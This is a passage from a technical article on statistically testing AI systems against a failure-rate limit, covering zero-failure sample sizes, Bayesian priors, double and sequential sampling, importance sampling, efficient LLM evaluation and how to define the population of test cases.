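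The mistake is common even among researchers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found studies that presented doubtful definitions of a confidence interval as the correct ones. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025) make the mistake in *ProbTest*, a paper on software testing. Their tool repeatedly runs a program that behaves randomly, and for a limit of 1% and a risk of 2% it requires 390 runs, the same number as the zero-failure rule. They correctly prove that a program at the limit will show at least one failure with a probability of about 98%. But they also write that if all the runs pass, "the property holds with probability" 98%, which doesn't follow.

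The earlier example of 100 systems, 90 of them just over the limit, shows why. Under the plan (299, 0), about 4.5 of the bad systems and 7.4 of the ten good ones pass, so 38% of the accepted systems are bad. Under (628, 2), nearly a third are bad. The zero-failure plan does worse because it rejects more of the good systems.

The upper bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright warn that it would be "very rash" to treat the two as equal in a critical application. Voas, Voas and Miller nevertheless use the bound to price insurance in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*. If a failure would cost a million dollars and the software has passed 1,000 tests, their formula gives a premium of about $3,000 per run at 95% confidence and about $4,600 at 99%, before the insurer's profit. Both premiums are for the same software with the same test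 results, so they can't both equal the expected loss.

### Starting from a uniform prior

The probability that the failure rate is at most 1% depends on the tester's starting distribution, or prior. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the probability after n clean tests that the true rate is at most p₀ is

1 − (1 − p₀)^(n + 1)

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the zero-failure rule has n + 1 in place of n, so 298 tests without a failure are enough for a 95% probability that the rate is at most 1%. Littlewood and Wright prove that this prior reduces the required number of tests by exactly one, however many failures there are. For a limit of 0.1% at the 99% level, for example, the uniform prior requires 4,602 tests with no failures or 6,635 with one, while the classical calculation requires 4,603 or 6,636.

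The numbers are almost the same, but the Bayesian statement is only as reliable as its prior. A uniform prior is odd for a trained system because it assigns a 50% probability to a failure rate above one half. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, argue that this prior makes estimates for rare events too pessimistic by pulling them towards one half.

A uniform prior can also be too optimistic. It implies that 95% of systems that pass the 299-case test meet the limit, but in the example only 62% do. The prior spreads most of its probability over rates such as 20% or 60%, which a few tests without failures rule out. The bad systems in the example have failure rates just above 1%, so they are much harder to tell from good ones. A prior based on real evidence about the system can therefore raise or lower the number of tests needed.

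Sometimes a user needs a single estimate of the failure rate rather than a bound. The observed rate is zero, and using it would remove the failure from any risk calculation. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the test results with a prior and with information about the inputs the software will receive. The user can adjust the estimate if assumptions about those inputs change. According to Voas and colleagues, the estimate is close to 1/n after n tests without a failure.

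With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate after n cases with no failures is 1/(n + 2), or 0.33% for 299 cases. Another method uses the failure rate at which 299 cases would have a 50% chance of producing no failures, which is 0.23%. Quigley and Revie's method gives about 1/(2.5n), or 0.13%. The highest estimate is about 2.5 times the lowest because a test with no failures is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

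When a test has no failures, some analysts estimate the failure rate as if they had seen one failure, or as if the next case will fail. Breitung and Maes object that this gives nearly the same estimate whether there were no failures or one. A uniform prior distinguishes the two results, because a single failure doubles the estimate from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2).

### Why a clean test can't show a failure rate of zero

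Breitung and Maes describe a Canadian broadcast from June 2013 in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because the site had never had a reported failure. An opponent replied that the risk could at best be "very small". The opponent was right, because no number of tests without a failure can prove that the risk is zero.

The zero-failure rule can't give a sample size for a limit rate of zero, because it would have to divide by ln(1), which is zero. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases passes 299 tests 97% of the time, almost as often as a system that never fails. After 29,956 tests without a failure, a rate of one in 10,000 is no longer plausible, but a system that fails once in a million cases would also pass all of those tests 97% of the time.

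A test with no failures doesn't make a long run of further successes likely. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the probability that the next m cases all pass after n cases without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 passes, the next 299 cases have only about a 50% chance of all passing, and the next 1,000 have a 23% chance. Littlewood gives the same rule for software that runs continuously. After a given time without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running that long again without one.

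Littlewood and Wright would prefer to state safety requirements as the chance that a system will handle a given number of future demands without failure, because users want to know how the system will perform rather than a bound on its failure rate. After 4,602 demands without a failure, their reactor program has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly and an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000.

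How much a given failure rate matters depends on how often the system is used. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a nuclear protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the system has a 94% chance of handling all 60 demands without a failure. An X-ray system with the same failure rate that reads 60 images a day has a 94% chance of reading one day's images without a failure.

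Confidence that a program has no faults at all must come mainly from evidence other than testing. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% probability that a system is perfect and a 90% probability that it fails once in 10,000 cases. After 299 tests without a failure, the probability that it is perfect has risen only to 10.3%. Bertolino and Strigini find confidence that faults are absent plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked with great effort, or for one kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. Trained models are poor candidates, and Kläs and colleagues think faults are likely to remain in components that learn from data.

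Clean tests are much better at ruling out high failure rates. According to the zero-failure rule, 29 clean cases are enough to reject a rate of 10% with 95% confidence, and one is enough to reject a rate of 100%. Ruling out such high rates can be useful even for software built to very high standards. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission and that a single realistic test would have revealed.

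## Can the same claim be supported with fewer tests?

The same claim can often be supported with fewer tests, at least on average. The plan (1,182, 6), for a limit rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.25%, takes 1,182 cases however good or bad the system is. A tester can save tests by stopping once the result is clear, by using evidence from before the test, or by testing more of the cases that are likely to fail. Stopping early requires no new assumptions about the system, but the other methods do.

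### A second sample only when needed

In double sampling, the tester starts with a smaller sample than a single plan would need. The tester accepts if there are very few failures and rejects if there are many. If the count falls in between, the tester draws a second sample and decides based on the combined number of failures. The textbook chapter *Some Fundamental Concepts in Acceptance Sampling* also mentions the psychological advantage of giving doubtful lots a second chance.

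This double plan meets the same two requirements as (1,182, 6), with both risks at most 5%:

- Test 602 random cases. Accept the system if at most one fails, and reject it if five or more fail.
- After two, three or four failures, test another 602 cases. Accept the system if at most six of all 1,204 cases fail.

A system can therefore pass in several ways, and its chance of passing is the sum of their probabilities. If X₁ and X₂ are the numbers of failures in the two samples, c₁ and r₁ the acceptance and rejection numbers for the first sample, and c₂ the acceptance number for both together, then

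P(accept) = P(X₁ ≤ c₁) + sum, for i = c₁ + 1 to r₁ − 1, of P(X₁ = i) × P(X₂ ≤ c₂ − i)

A system with a failure rate of 1% passes on the first sample 1.67% of the time. It has two failures in that sample 4.35% of the time, and then a 28.1% chance of at most four more in the second, which adds 1.22% to its chance of passing. Three failures in the first sample add 1.30% and four add 0.80%, so the consumer's risk is 4.99%. The producer's risk is 4.1%, slightly more than the single plan's 3.1%.

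The number of tests now depends on the results. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the formula for its average, the average sample number (ASN):

ASN = n₁ + n₂ × P(c₁ < X₁ < r₁)

A system with the acceptable failure rate of 0.25% needs the second sample of 602 tests about 43% of the time, so it takes 858 tests on average. The average is highest for systems that fail about 0.5% of the time, which need the second sample 62% of the time, but it's still below 1,000. But whenever the tester needs the second sample, the total is 1,204 tests, 22 more than under the single plan.

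Splitting the test into more samples lowers the average number of inspections again. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan with up to six samples of 46 that gives about the same protection as a single sample of 134, although a lot could need as many as 276 inspections. ISO's 2026 standard offers single, double and multiple plans and, according to Quality Magazine's *quality edge*, now explains how users can draw a plan's ASN curve themselves.

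Double sampling is awkward when results are slow. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of microbiological food tests that take two or three days. The delay hardly matters if a program grades a model's outputs, but it does if a panel of radiologists has to meet again to grade the second sample. The tester also has to set aside all 1,204 cases beforehand, even though they may not need the second half.

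### Stopping when the result is certain

Under the plan (1,182, 6), a system is rejected at its seventh failure, whatever happens in the remaining cases. Stopping there is called curtailment, and it doesn't change either risk. With curtailment, a system with a 2% failure rate needs about 350 tests on average, one at 1% needs 692, and one at 0.25% still needs 1,176 because it rarely reaches seven failures. Curtailment therefore saves tests mainly on systems that will be rejected.

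Accepting a system as soon as the upper confidence bound falls to 1% raises the consumer's risk, because the system gets several chances to pass. It would pass with no failures after 299 cases, one after 473, and so on up to six after 1,182. The second chance, at 473 cases, raises the risk from 5% to 7.6%, and all seven chances together raise it to 13.6%. With no limit on the number of tests, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would eventually pass.

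Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call this practice "peeking". They propose using group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials, instead. The tester fixes the number of looks in advance and applies a stricter threshold at each one, so the chance of a wrong conclusion across all looks stays at the chosen level.

### Wald's sequential test

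The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a decision after every case. The sequential probability ratio test compares how probable the results so far would be at the limit rate p₂ and at the acceptable rate p₁. After n cases with d failures, the ratio is

R = (p₂ / p₁)^d × ((1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁))^(n − d)

Let R be the likelihood of the test results at a failure rate of 1% divided by their likelihood at a rate of 0.25%. Each failure multiplies R by four, and each correct output multiplies it by about 0.9925. The tester accepts the system when R falls to 1/20, rejects it when R reaches 20, and otherwise tests another case. A system without failures passes after 397 cases, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 185 cases. Three failures within the first 157 cases lead to rejection.

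The number 20 comes from the 5% risks. Every series of results that ends in acceptance is at least 20 times as probable at 0.25% as at 1%. At 0.25%, the probabilities of all these series add up to at most 100%, so at 1% they add up to at most 5%. The same argument in reverse limits the producer's risk. (Wald's usual thresholds, which are 19 and 1/19 here, save a few tests but keep to the chosen risks only approximately.)

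The average numbers of tests are:

| True failure rate | Single plan, stopped at the seventh failure | Double plan | Sequential test (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,182 | 676 | 490 |
| 0.25% | 1,176 | 858 | 690 |
| 0.5% | 1,075 | 973 | 990 |
| 1% | 692 | 761 | 500 |
| 2% | 350 | 606 | 180 |

The sequential test saves the most test cases on systems that are clearly good or clearly bad. On systems in between, it saves few, and a single run can take many more than 1,182 cases because the test has no upper limit.

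A tester can set a maximum number of cases for a sequential test, but this may weaken the guarantee. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying its acceptance number, and write that the statistical guarantees still hold. They hold only approximately, because a bad system can pass either early or at the end. If the sequential test above stopped at 1,182 cases and accepted up to six failures, a system with a failure rate at the limit would pass about 7% of the time. With the binomial distribution, Klie and colleagues use a maximum of three times the single plan's sample size, which has almost no effect on the risk.

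### Early stopping on annotated data

Klie and colleagues tried these plans on two collections of labelled text whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, news sentences with the names marked, 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 2.0% of the labels were wrong. The strict setting had an acceptable rate of 1%, a limit rate of 3%, and risks of 1% for the producer and 10% for the consumer. In the relaxed setting, the rates were 2% and 5% and the risks 5% and 20%. Over 1,000 simulated inspections, the average numbers of checks were:

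| Data and setting | Single | Double | Double, curtailed | Sequential | Sequential, curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, strict | 585 | 720 | 361 | 92 | 92 |
| CoNLL, relaxed | 278 | 314 | 185 | 92 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 758 | 683 | 627 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 350 | 348 | 620 | 155 |

The CoNLL labels were far worse than either limit, so sequential tests rejected them after about 92 checks. In the strict setting, the IMDB error rate was midway between the acceptable rate and the limit, and even the best sequential plan saved only a third of the checks. Estimating the CoNLL error rate with a confidence interval in the strict setting, rather than only accepting or rejecting the labels, would have taken 803 to 1,389 checks.

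Double plans without curtailment took more checks than single plans in all four cases. One reason is that these plans reject after the first sample only if it alone has more errors than the total allowed in both samples. If the double plan for the 1% limit used this rule, it would need two samples of 608, and a system at the limit would need about 960 tests on average instead of 761.

Two of the results don't fit the theory. The uncurtailed sequential test took 620 checks on IMDB in the relaxed setting, where the error rate was almost exactly the acceptable rate. Wald's approximation predicts fewer than 200, so the test may have been programmed incorrectly. The single plans are also larger than the stated risks require. The plan for the relaxed setting uses 305 checks, but the binomial formula gives 226, with eight errors allowed. The table is therefore more useful for comparing methods than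 for choosing a sample size.

### Counting earlier evidence

A tester who has good reason to trust a system may want to run fewer tests. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* gives a procedure for this. The tester describes what is known about the failure rate with a prior, then finds the smallest sample that, if it contains no failures, makes it at least 95% probable that the failure rate is within the limit. The acceptance number is the largest number of failures that keeps this probability at 95% or more.

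For priors from the beta family with parameters 1 and b, the calculation is short. After n clean cases, the probability that the failure rate is at most p₀ is 1 − (1 − p₀)^(b + n), so the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀) − b

The prior therefore has the same effect as b tests without a failure. For a limit of 10%, the zero-failure rule requires 29 cases. In the paper's example, a consumer's prior with b = 9 reduces this to 20, and a more optimistic producer's prior with b = 26 reduces it to three. A lot that is exactly 10% defective passes a test of three items 73% of the time, so nearly all the confidence in that case comes from the producer's prior.

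The same happens with a limit of 1%. A developer whose earlier systems failed about 0.5% of the time might choose b = 200, which implies an 87% probability, before any testing, that the new system meets the limit. The developer then needs 99 clean cases instead of 299. If the prior is right, a system that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. But suppose that 90 of 100 systems are just over the limit, as in the earlier example. About 33 of those 90 and nine of the other ten would pass the 99-case test, so nearly four in five accepted systems would be over the limit.

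In the paper, the producer and the consumer can have separate priors, which can lead to very different results. If one item in a sample of 20 fails, the consumer's prior leads to rejection, but under the producer's prior the lot still has a 95% probability of meeting the 10% limit. A buyer should therefore ask which prior a developer used and what evidence supports it.

*Two-stage sampling plans for auditing and for inspection under prior information* (ISO 28596, 2022) replaces the prior with a choice between low, medium and high "Trust". All its plans are double plans that accept on the first sample only if it contains no failures. With a tolerance of 1% and a confidence level of 70%, the first and second sample sizes are 181 and 797 for low trust, and 120 and 557 for high trust.

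Higher trust raises the chance of accepting a bad system. A system with a 2% failure rate has about a 3% chance of passing with low trust and about a 10% chance with high trust. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes more than half the time in both cases. The tolerance in this standard is therefore not a limit rate, and a developer can't use these plans to declare "at most 1%" with a small consumer's risk.

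Early stopping makes the share of failures in the sample a biased estimate of the true rate, although the standard calls it unbiased. Under the high-trust plan, a system with a 1% failure rate has no failures in the first 120 cases 30% of the time. Testing then stops with an estimate of zero, and no second sample is drawn to correct it. Over many tests of such a system, the estimates average about 0.75%.

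The draft report ISO/DTR 24962 describes three ways to use prior information. The risk-based approach resembles the conformance-probability plans. The utility-based approach weighs the costs of testing, recalls and lost reputation against the benefits of acceptance, so a dangerous product that is cheap to test should get a larger sample than a harmless one that is expensive to test. The third approach, for a series of lots, updates the prior after each lot and gives older data less weight. This approach seems to suit a model that its developer updates often, although someone still has to decide how far test results from the old version apply to the new one.

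### Testing likely failures more often

A good system gets almost every case in a random sample right. If the tester knows which cases are likely to fail, testing more of them can make the estimate more precise.

Suppose that 90% of a hospital's X-rays are sharp and 10% are blurred, and that the system fails on 0.1% of the sharp images and 4.1% of the blurred ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1% = 0.5%. In stratified sampling, the tester samples each group separately and combines the results in the same way:

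p̂ = sum over the groups h of W_h × (failures in group h / n_h)

W_h is the group's share of real cases and n_h is its number of tests. Sampling the groups in their natural proportions improves precision by only about 3% in this example. Neyman allocation, the most precise method, makes n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the expected failure rate in the group. With this method, 468 tests, 276 on sharp images and 192 (41%) on blurred ones, give an estimate as precise as 1,000 random tests would.

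But with this allocation, a test with no failures supports a weaker claim. If all 468 cases pass, the tester can rule out an overall failure rate above 0.97% with 95% confidence, whereas 468 random cases with no failures would rule out anything above 0.64%. The limit is higher because sharp images make up 90% of real cases but only 59% of the tests (276 of 468). Neyman's allocation is designed for estimating a failure rate when the group rates are roughly known, not for ruling out high rates with a zero-failure test.

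Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. The tester draws case x with a chosen probability Q(x) instead of its real probability P(x), then weights each failure to compensate:

p̂ = (1/n) × sum over the test cases of f(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If half of the tested X-rays are blurred instead of a tenth, each failure on a blurred image counts as 0.2 failures and each failure on a sharp one as 1.8. In 1,000 tests, the expected 20.5 failures on blurred images and 0.5 on sharp ones give a weighted total of 20.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5, which is the correct rate of 0.5%. Such weights can also adapt a sample to a modelled application domain, if someone knows how common each kind of case is there.

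Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested this approach on image classifiers. Their method, DeepEST, chooses most test images by signs of trouble, such as low confidence in the classifier's answer or a large distance from the training images, and picks the rest at random. At step k it uses an estimator named after Hansen and Hurwitz:

z_k = (1/N) × (failures found before step k + y_k / q_k)

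N is the number of images available, y_k is 1 if the new image is a failure and 0 otherwise, and q_k is the method's probability of choosing that image. The final failure rate is the average over all steps, with the first image's result counted directly.

The comparison covered five combinations of classifier and data, with 200 tests each time and 30 repetitions. On a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong on 0.95% of images, random sampling found 1.9 failures on average and the version guided by low confidence found 44.6. Finding more failures helps a developer who wants to fix them, but the low-confidence version estimated the failure rate less precisely than random sampling in all five comparisons. A version that combined confidence with distance was about eight times as precise as random sampling on the digit classifier, but less precise on two of the five combinations. One of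 those two used a classifier for 100 kinds of object that was often wrong when its confidence was high, so its confidence was a poor guide to its failures.

### Failures that the tester doesn't expect

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every kind of failing case could be selected. Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's images come from an old portable scanner, the system fails on all of them, and the tester's selection method never picks them. The estimated failure rate will then be half a percentage point too low on average, and more tests chosen the same way won't reveal the error.

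A tiny chance of selection hardly helps. If the method picks a portable-scanner image once in 100,000 draws, each one has a weight of 0.005 / 0.00001 = 500. A test of 1,000 cases misses these images 99% of the time and underestimates the failure rate. In the remaining 1%, a single image adds 50 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average over many tests but wrong in almost every individual test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can make the estimator collapse even while the test is finding more failures.

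A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the cases from the real distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed ten. For failures nobody expected, though, a test of 1,000 cases may be little more informative than the 100 random cases it contains.

### Recent work on language models

Much recent research tries to make testing large language models less expensive. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on estimating a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from only some of the questions. On some widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions gave nearly the same result as the full set. How many questions can be left out depends on difficulty, and telling two similar models apart can take almost the whole benchmark. Methods that rely on the results of older models may lose their advantage over random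 sampling when a new model is much better than those models.

These methods predict the result of the full test. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, even a perfect prediction from 200 of them gives no more evidence about future cases than running all 1,000 would. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, explicitly treat the benchmark as a fixed population, like a production lot of lamps. Their method uses the results of earlier models to choose each question and corrects for the uneven selection. It needs up to five times fewer questions than random selection for an equally narrow confidence interval. The guarantee covers the model's accuracy on that set of questions and holds only approximately for finite samples. They calculate that one simple bound valid at any sample size would be useless, because after 1,200 questions its margin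 would still be plus or minus 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Early stopping has also greatly reduced the number of tests, but for less precise claims than "at most 1%". Arviv and colleagues skipped 80% of the test cases on a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, accepting an uncertainty of ±2.5 percentage points. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough. With the same margin, it cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% in nine settings. Its scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 percentage points, which matters little for a score of 80% but is more than half of a 1% limit.

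Pilditch's tool is more conservative when the measured success rate is below 1%, to avoid missing rare successes, such as a model completing a dangerous task once in many attempts. It has no such safeguard for a model that succeeds 99% of the time. A tester with a failure-rate claim should therefore count failures instead of successes and choose a much narrower margin.

The largest savings come from importance sampling when failures are concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method tests random versions until it finds some failures, then samples more often from the values those failures share. For one combination of problem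 and model, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to produce an equally narrow interval.

That was the best case. It used the majority vote of 16 answers, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With a vote of four answers, the gain on the same problem was only 1.06. On another problem, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were spread more evenly, the method saved almost no tests. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations with too few observed failures, and the method needs at least one failure to determine where to sample. They knew the exact probability of every version of a problem, which nobody knows for the questions real users will ask.

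Some methods instead look for rare bad answers to a given question, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared importance sampling with brute-force testing on a set of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate sampling distribution by repeatedly shifting effort to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods reduce the number of answers needed per question, but a claim about all users' questions still requires a large enough sample of questions.

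## Which population do the test cases represent?

A developer who claims that an X-ray system fails in at most 1% of cases has to define the cases first, because the failure rate depends on which cases are included. A lamp buyer doesn't have to define the lot, because the 1,000 lamps already exist.

### What a valid test needs

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) compares a trained system with a knife that its maker developed on apples, broccoli and watermelons. In use, the knife can't cut one variety of apple and squashes crooked cucumbers, and outside the kitchen it fails most of the time. "Cutting vegetables" is therefore too vague a purpose to have a failure rate. A buyer could instead ask how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The answer would probably be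 different for a commercial kitchen or a household in China.

They set three requirements for judging whether a trained system works well enough:

- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for a tester to draw random cases from it
- minimum performance requirements that reflect the risks people are willing to accept
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent random cases from the domain

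The definition of the population has to describe how someone could, in theory, collect one random case at a time, because nobody can write down a formula for the probability of every possible X-ray. For a medical system, this description includes the specification of the X-ray machine, the instructions for positioning patients and the patients' ethnicity. Engineers who know the field but didn't build the system should all understand it in the same way.

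The minimum performance comes from a risk analysis. In classical engineering, a risk manager takes the probability that a part will fail as given. For a trained model, Nessler and colleagues want the risk analysis to set that probability as a target that the developer must meet. The limit rate in a sampling plan is such a target.

They also argue that calling a test set "representative" is meaningless unless someone drew it at random from a well-defined distribution after training ended. This rules out fixed public test sets, because information about them can leak into training. Developers can still fill the training set with rare or artificial cases if that improves the system.

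Nessler and colleagues write that only a precise domain definition and a statistical test on that domain separate a trustworthy AI system from a carelessly assembled one. The three of them later contributed to the TÜV AUSTRIA white paper by Schweighofer and colleagues, which is more cautious and calls it "an illusion" that performance tests alone are enough.

### Cases outside the domain

A domain definition also has to exclude cases. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), a guide for developers, gives the examples of a photo taken in complete darkness for a system that recognises people, and a cake recipe typed into a chatbot that repairs internet connections. Errors on these inputs would not count as failures. Other boundaries are a matter of choice. In another of the guide's examples, a language model reads about a series of coin flips and has to work out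 which side ends up on top, and texts with too many flips are outside its domain.

Excluding difficult cases makes a claim easier to support. The X-ray system in the stratified-sampling example fails on 0.1% of sharp images and 4.1% of blurred ones, or 0.5% overall. A test for "at most 1%" needs 3,137 cases to give the system a 95% chance of passing. If the developer limits the domain to sharp images, 628 are enough. This is acceptable, but the claim no longer covers the one image in ten that is blurred, and someone at the hospital has to remove those images before the system labels them.

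### A definition in three parts

Schweighofer and colleagues put the first requirement into a document they call a Stochastic Application Domain Definition. Its first part describes how the cases arise and where the system will operate. The second lists technical conditions for the inputs, such as camera settings and resolution. An informed person can use these two parts to decide whether a case belongs to the domain. The third part explains how to draw independent cases, and so determines how often each kind of case appears in the test. The result is the reference distribution, the probability distribution over inputs to which the failure rate refers.

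Their example is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The parts come from one type of machine, which several companies in Austria use. A company that wants the system first checks whether its parts have the right sizes and colours and whether its photos are sharp enough. It then has to find out what the advertised accuracy means. Suppose that 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. The tester can draw parts at random from production or take equal numbers of each colour, with very different results:

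| System | Accuracy on random parts | Accuracy on equal numbers of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| Gets all blue parts and no red parts right | 80% | 50% |
| Gets all blue parts and 60% of red parts right | 92% | 80% |

An advertised accuracy of 80% could therefore describe either system. Testing on randomly chosen parts shows how often the system will be right in the factory. Testing on equal numbers of each colour shows more clearly whether it works for both, but Schweighofer and colleagues point out that this may give too much weight to a colour that is very rare in production.

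A definition in ordinary language can have the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer defines the domain as "chest X-rays from the region's two hospitals". The larger hospital takes 9,000 images a year and the system fails on 0.2% of them, while the smaller one takes 1,000 and the system fails on 4%. A tester who draws at random from all 10,000 images will find a failure rate of about 0.58%, but one who first picks a hospital at random and then one of its images will find about 2.1%. Both methods fit the definition, but only the first gives a rate below 1%.

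Definitions often go wrong in simpler ways. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found systems intended for use throughout Europe that developers had trained and tested only on data from German-speaking countries. They also found developers who had simulated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images.

### The average informed user

People will understand a developer's definition of the domain slightly differently, however carefully it is worded. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and borrow a solution from product liability law, which judges a label or instruction by how a hypothetical average consumer would understand it. They treat the domain as what an "average informed user" would understand the text to mean, combining the interpretations of many reasonably informed people.

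This gives an auditor a way to settle a dispute, but it doesn't limit how far the interpretations can differ. When the limit rate is low, a disagreement over a small share of the cases can change the failure rate by as much as the entire limit. Suppose 1% of a hospital's images come from portable scanners, and the definition doesn't mention them. If the system fails on all of these images and on 0.5% of the others, its failure rate is 0.5% for a reader who leaves them out and about 1.5% for one who includes them. As a precaution, two people can independently draw samples using the same written definition and compare them before the test begins.

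### Writing the probabilities down

Wiesbrock prefers to state the proportions explicitly, and gives an example to show why they matter. A developer promises a customer in Germany that a system will tell cats from dogs correctly in 90% of photos. The system is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two testers, who choose 1,000 photos each:

| Photos | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
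|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to Germany's dogs and cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would confirm the promise and the second would reject it, although neither has mislabelled a photo or miscalculated. The last row assumes that Germany has three dogs for every four cats and that people photograph them in the same ratio.

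Wiesbrock proposes describing a domain with a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain and their properties. For the pet photos, it might contain cats and dogs, long and short snouts, and a few colours. Every combination, such as a brown dog with a long snout, is a class, and each photo belongs to exactly one class. The extension assigns each class a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, black dogs have a probability of 1/7. A computer then draws classes at random according to these probabilities, and the tester finds or generates a matching photo for each.

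A realistic domain has too many classes to enter their probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, with tracks, signals, weather and road traffic. The modeler states how common each property, such as strong wind or a sharp curve, is by itself, and uses simple functions to describe dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians being out on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations and recalculates them whenever the modeler changes something.

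The classes should be fine enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, a condition that Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis. He admits that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as is practical. The condition isn't necessary if the tester draws real cases at random within each class, because their failure rate is then a fair estimate for the class even if some cases are much harder than others. But if the tester generates the cases or picks convenient ones, a class whose cases vary in difficulty can give a misleading result.

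A customer can read an explicit model and object to it, for example because it contains too little fog. Developers can also use it to test combinations that would take years to photograph. But it can only generate what its author has thought of, whereas a random draw from the hospital's archive would include images from portable scanners in the right proportion even if nobody knew they mattered. Nessler and colleagues accept artificial test cases under some conditions, if the developer can give precise mathematical reasons, but hold that valid testing relies on real-world data.

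The two approaches also differ on training data. Wiesbrock wants it to have the same proportions as the domain, while Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that representative training data could guarantee a fair model. A failure-rate claim doesn't depend on who is right, because the test measures the finished system.

### Two small experiments

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested how much the selection of cases matters. Software testers often use combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of input properties with few tests. Pairwise testing, for example, includes every combination of two properties at least once. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes rare combinations far too common. If half the X-rays in a test were blurred instead of a tenth, the system from the earlier example would appear to fail 2.1% of the time instead of 0.5%.

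Their first experiment used an object detector and COCO, a large collection of labelled photos, which they described with a simple ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. They compared random samples with samples of the same size that covered all combinations of two, three or four properties. The more properties the combinations had to include, the less the samples resembled the original data. They concluded that combinatorial testing will never reproduce the developer's quality figures. "Never" is too strong, because a system that failed equally often on every kind of photo would get the same score with any selection, but few systems fail so evenly.

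In the second experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise attributes of pedestrians in PETA, another collection of labelled images. The developer's accuracy was about 95.5%. A test set that gave all attribute values equal weight produced a clearly different result, while one that matched the frequency of each attribute came much closer to 95.5%. The result was nearly the same whether the frequencies came from PETA or from the researchers' own estimates, based on web statistics and personal experience. Modelling how the attributes depend on one another improved the result further. The researchers refer to a separate paper, *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (2024), for the details.

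These experiments are good evidence that proportions matter and that rough estimates of them can be useful. But the test images in both experiments came from the training data, so the results don't show that the systems would be equally accurate on a real street. Wiesbrock and Großmann present the second experiment only as a check that their method agrees with the developer's figure when both use the same data. The precision may also be too low for a strict claim, because an estimate within one percentage point of 95.5% can have an error as large as a 1% failure-rate limit.

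### Reweighting old results

A tester with results from a badly proportioned test set can often still use them. Wiesbrock suggests sorting the old test cases into the classes of the domain model and weighting each case by its class's share of the domain divided by that class's share of the test set, as in importance sampling. For the first tester of the pet system, each dog photo would count as about 4.3 photos and each cat photo as about 0.63. Both testers would then report 90.7%. Labeling old cases by class is usually much less work than collecting new ones.

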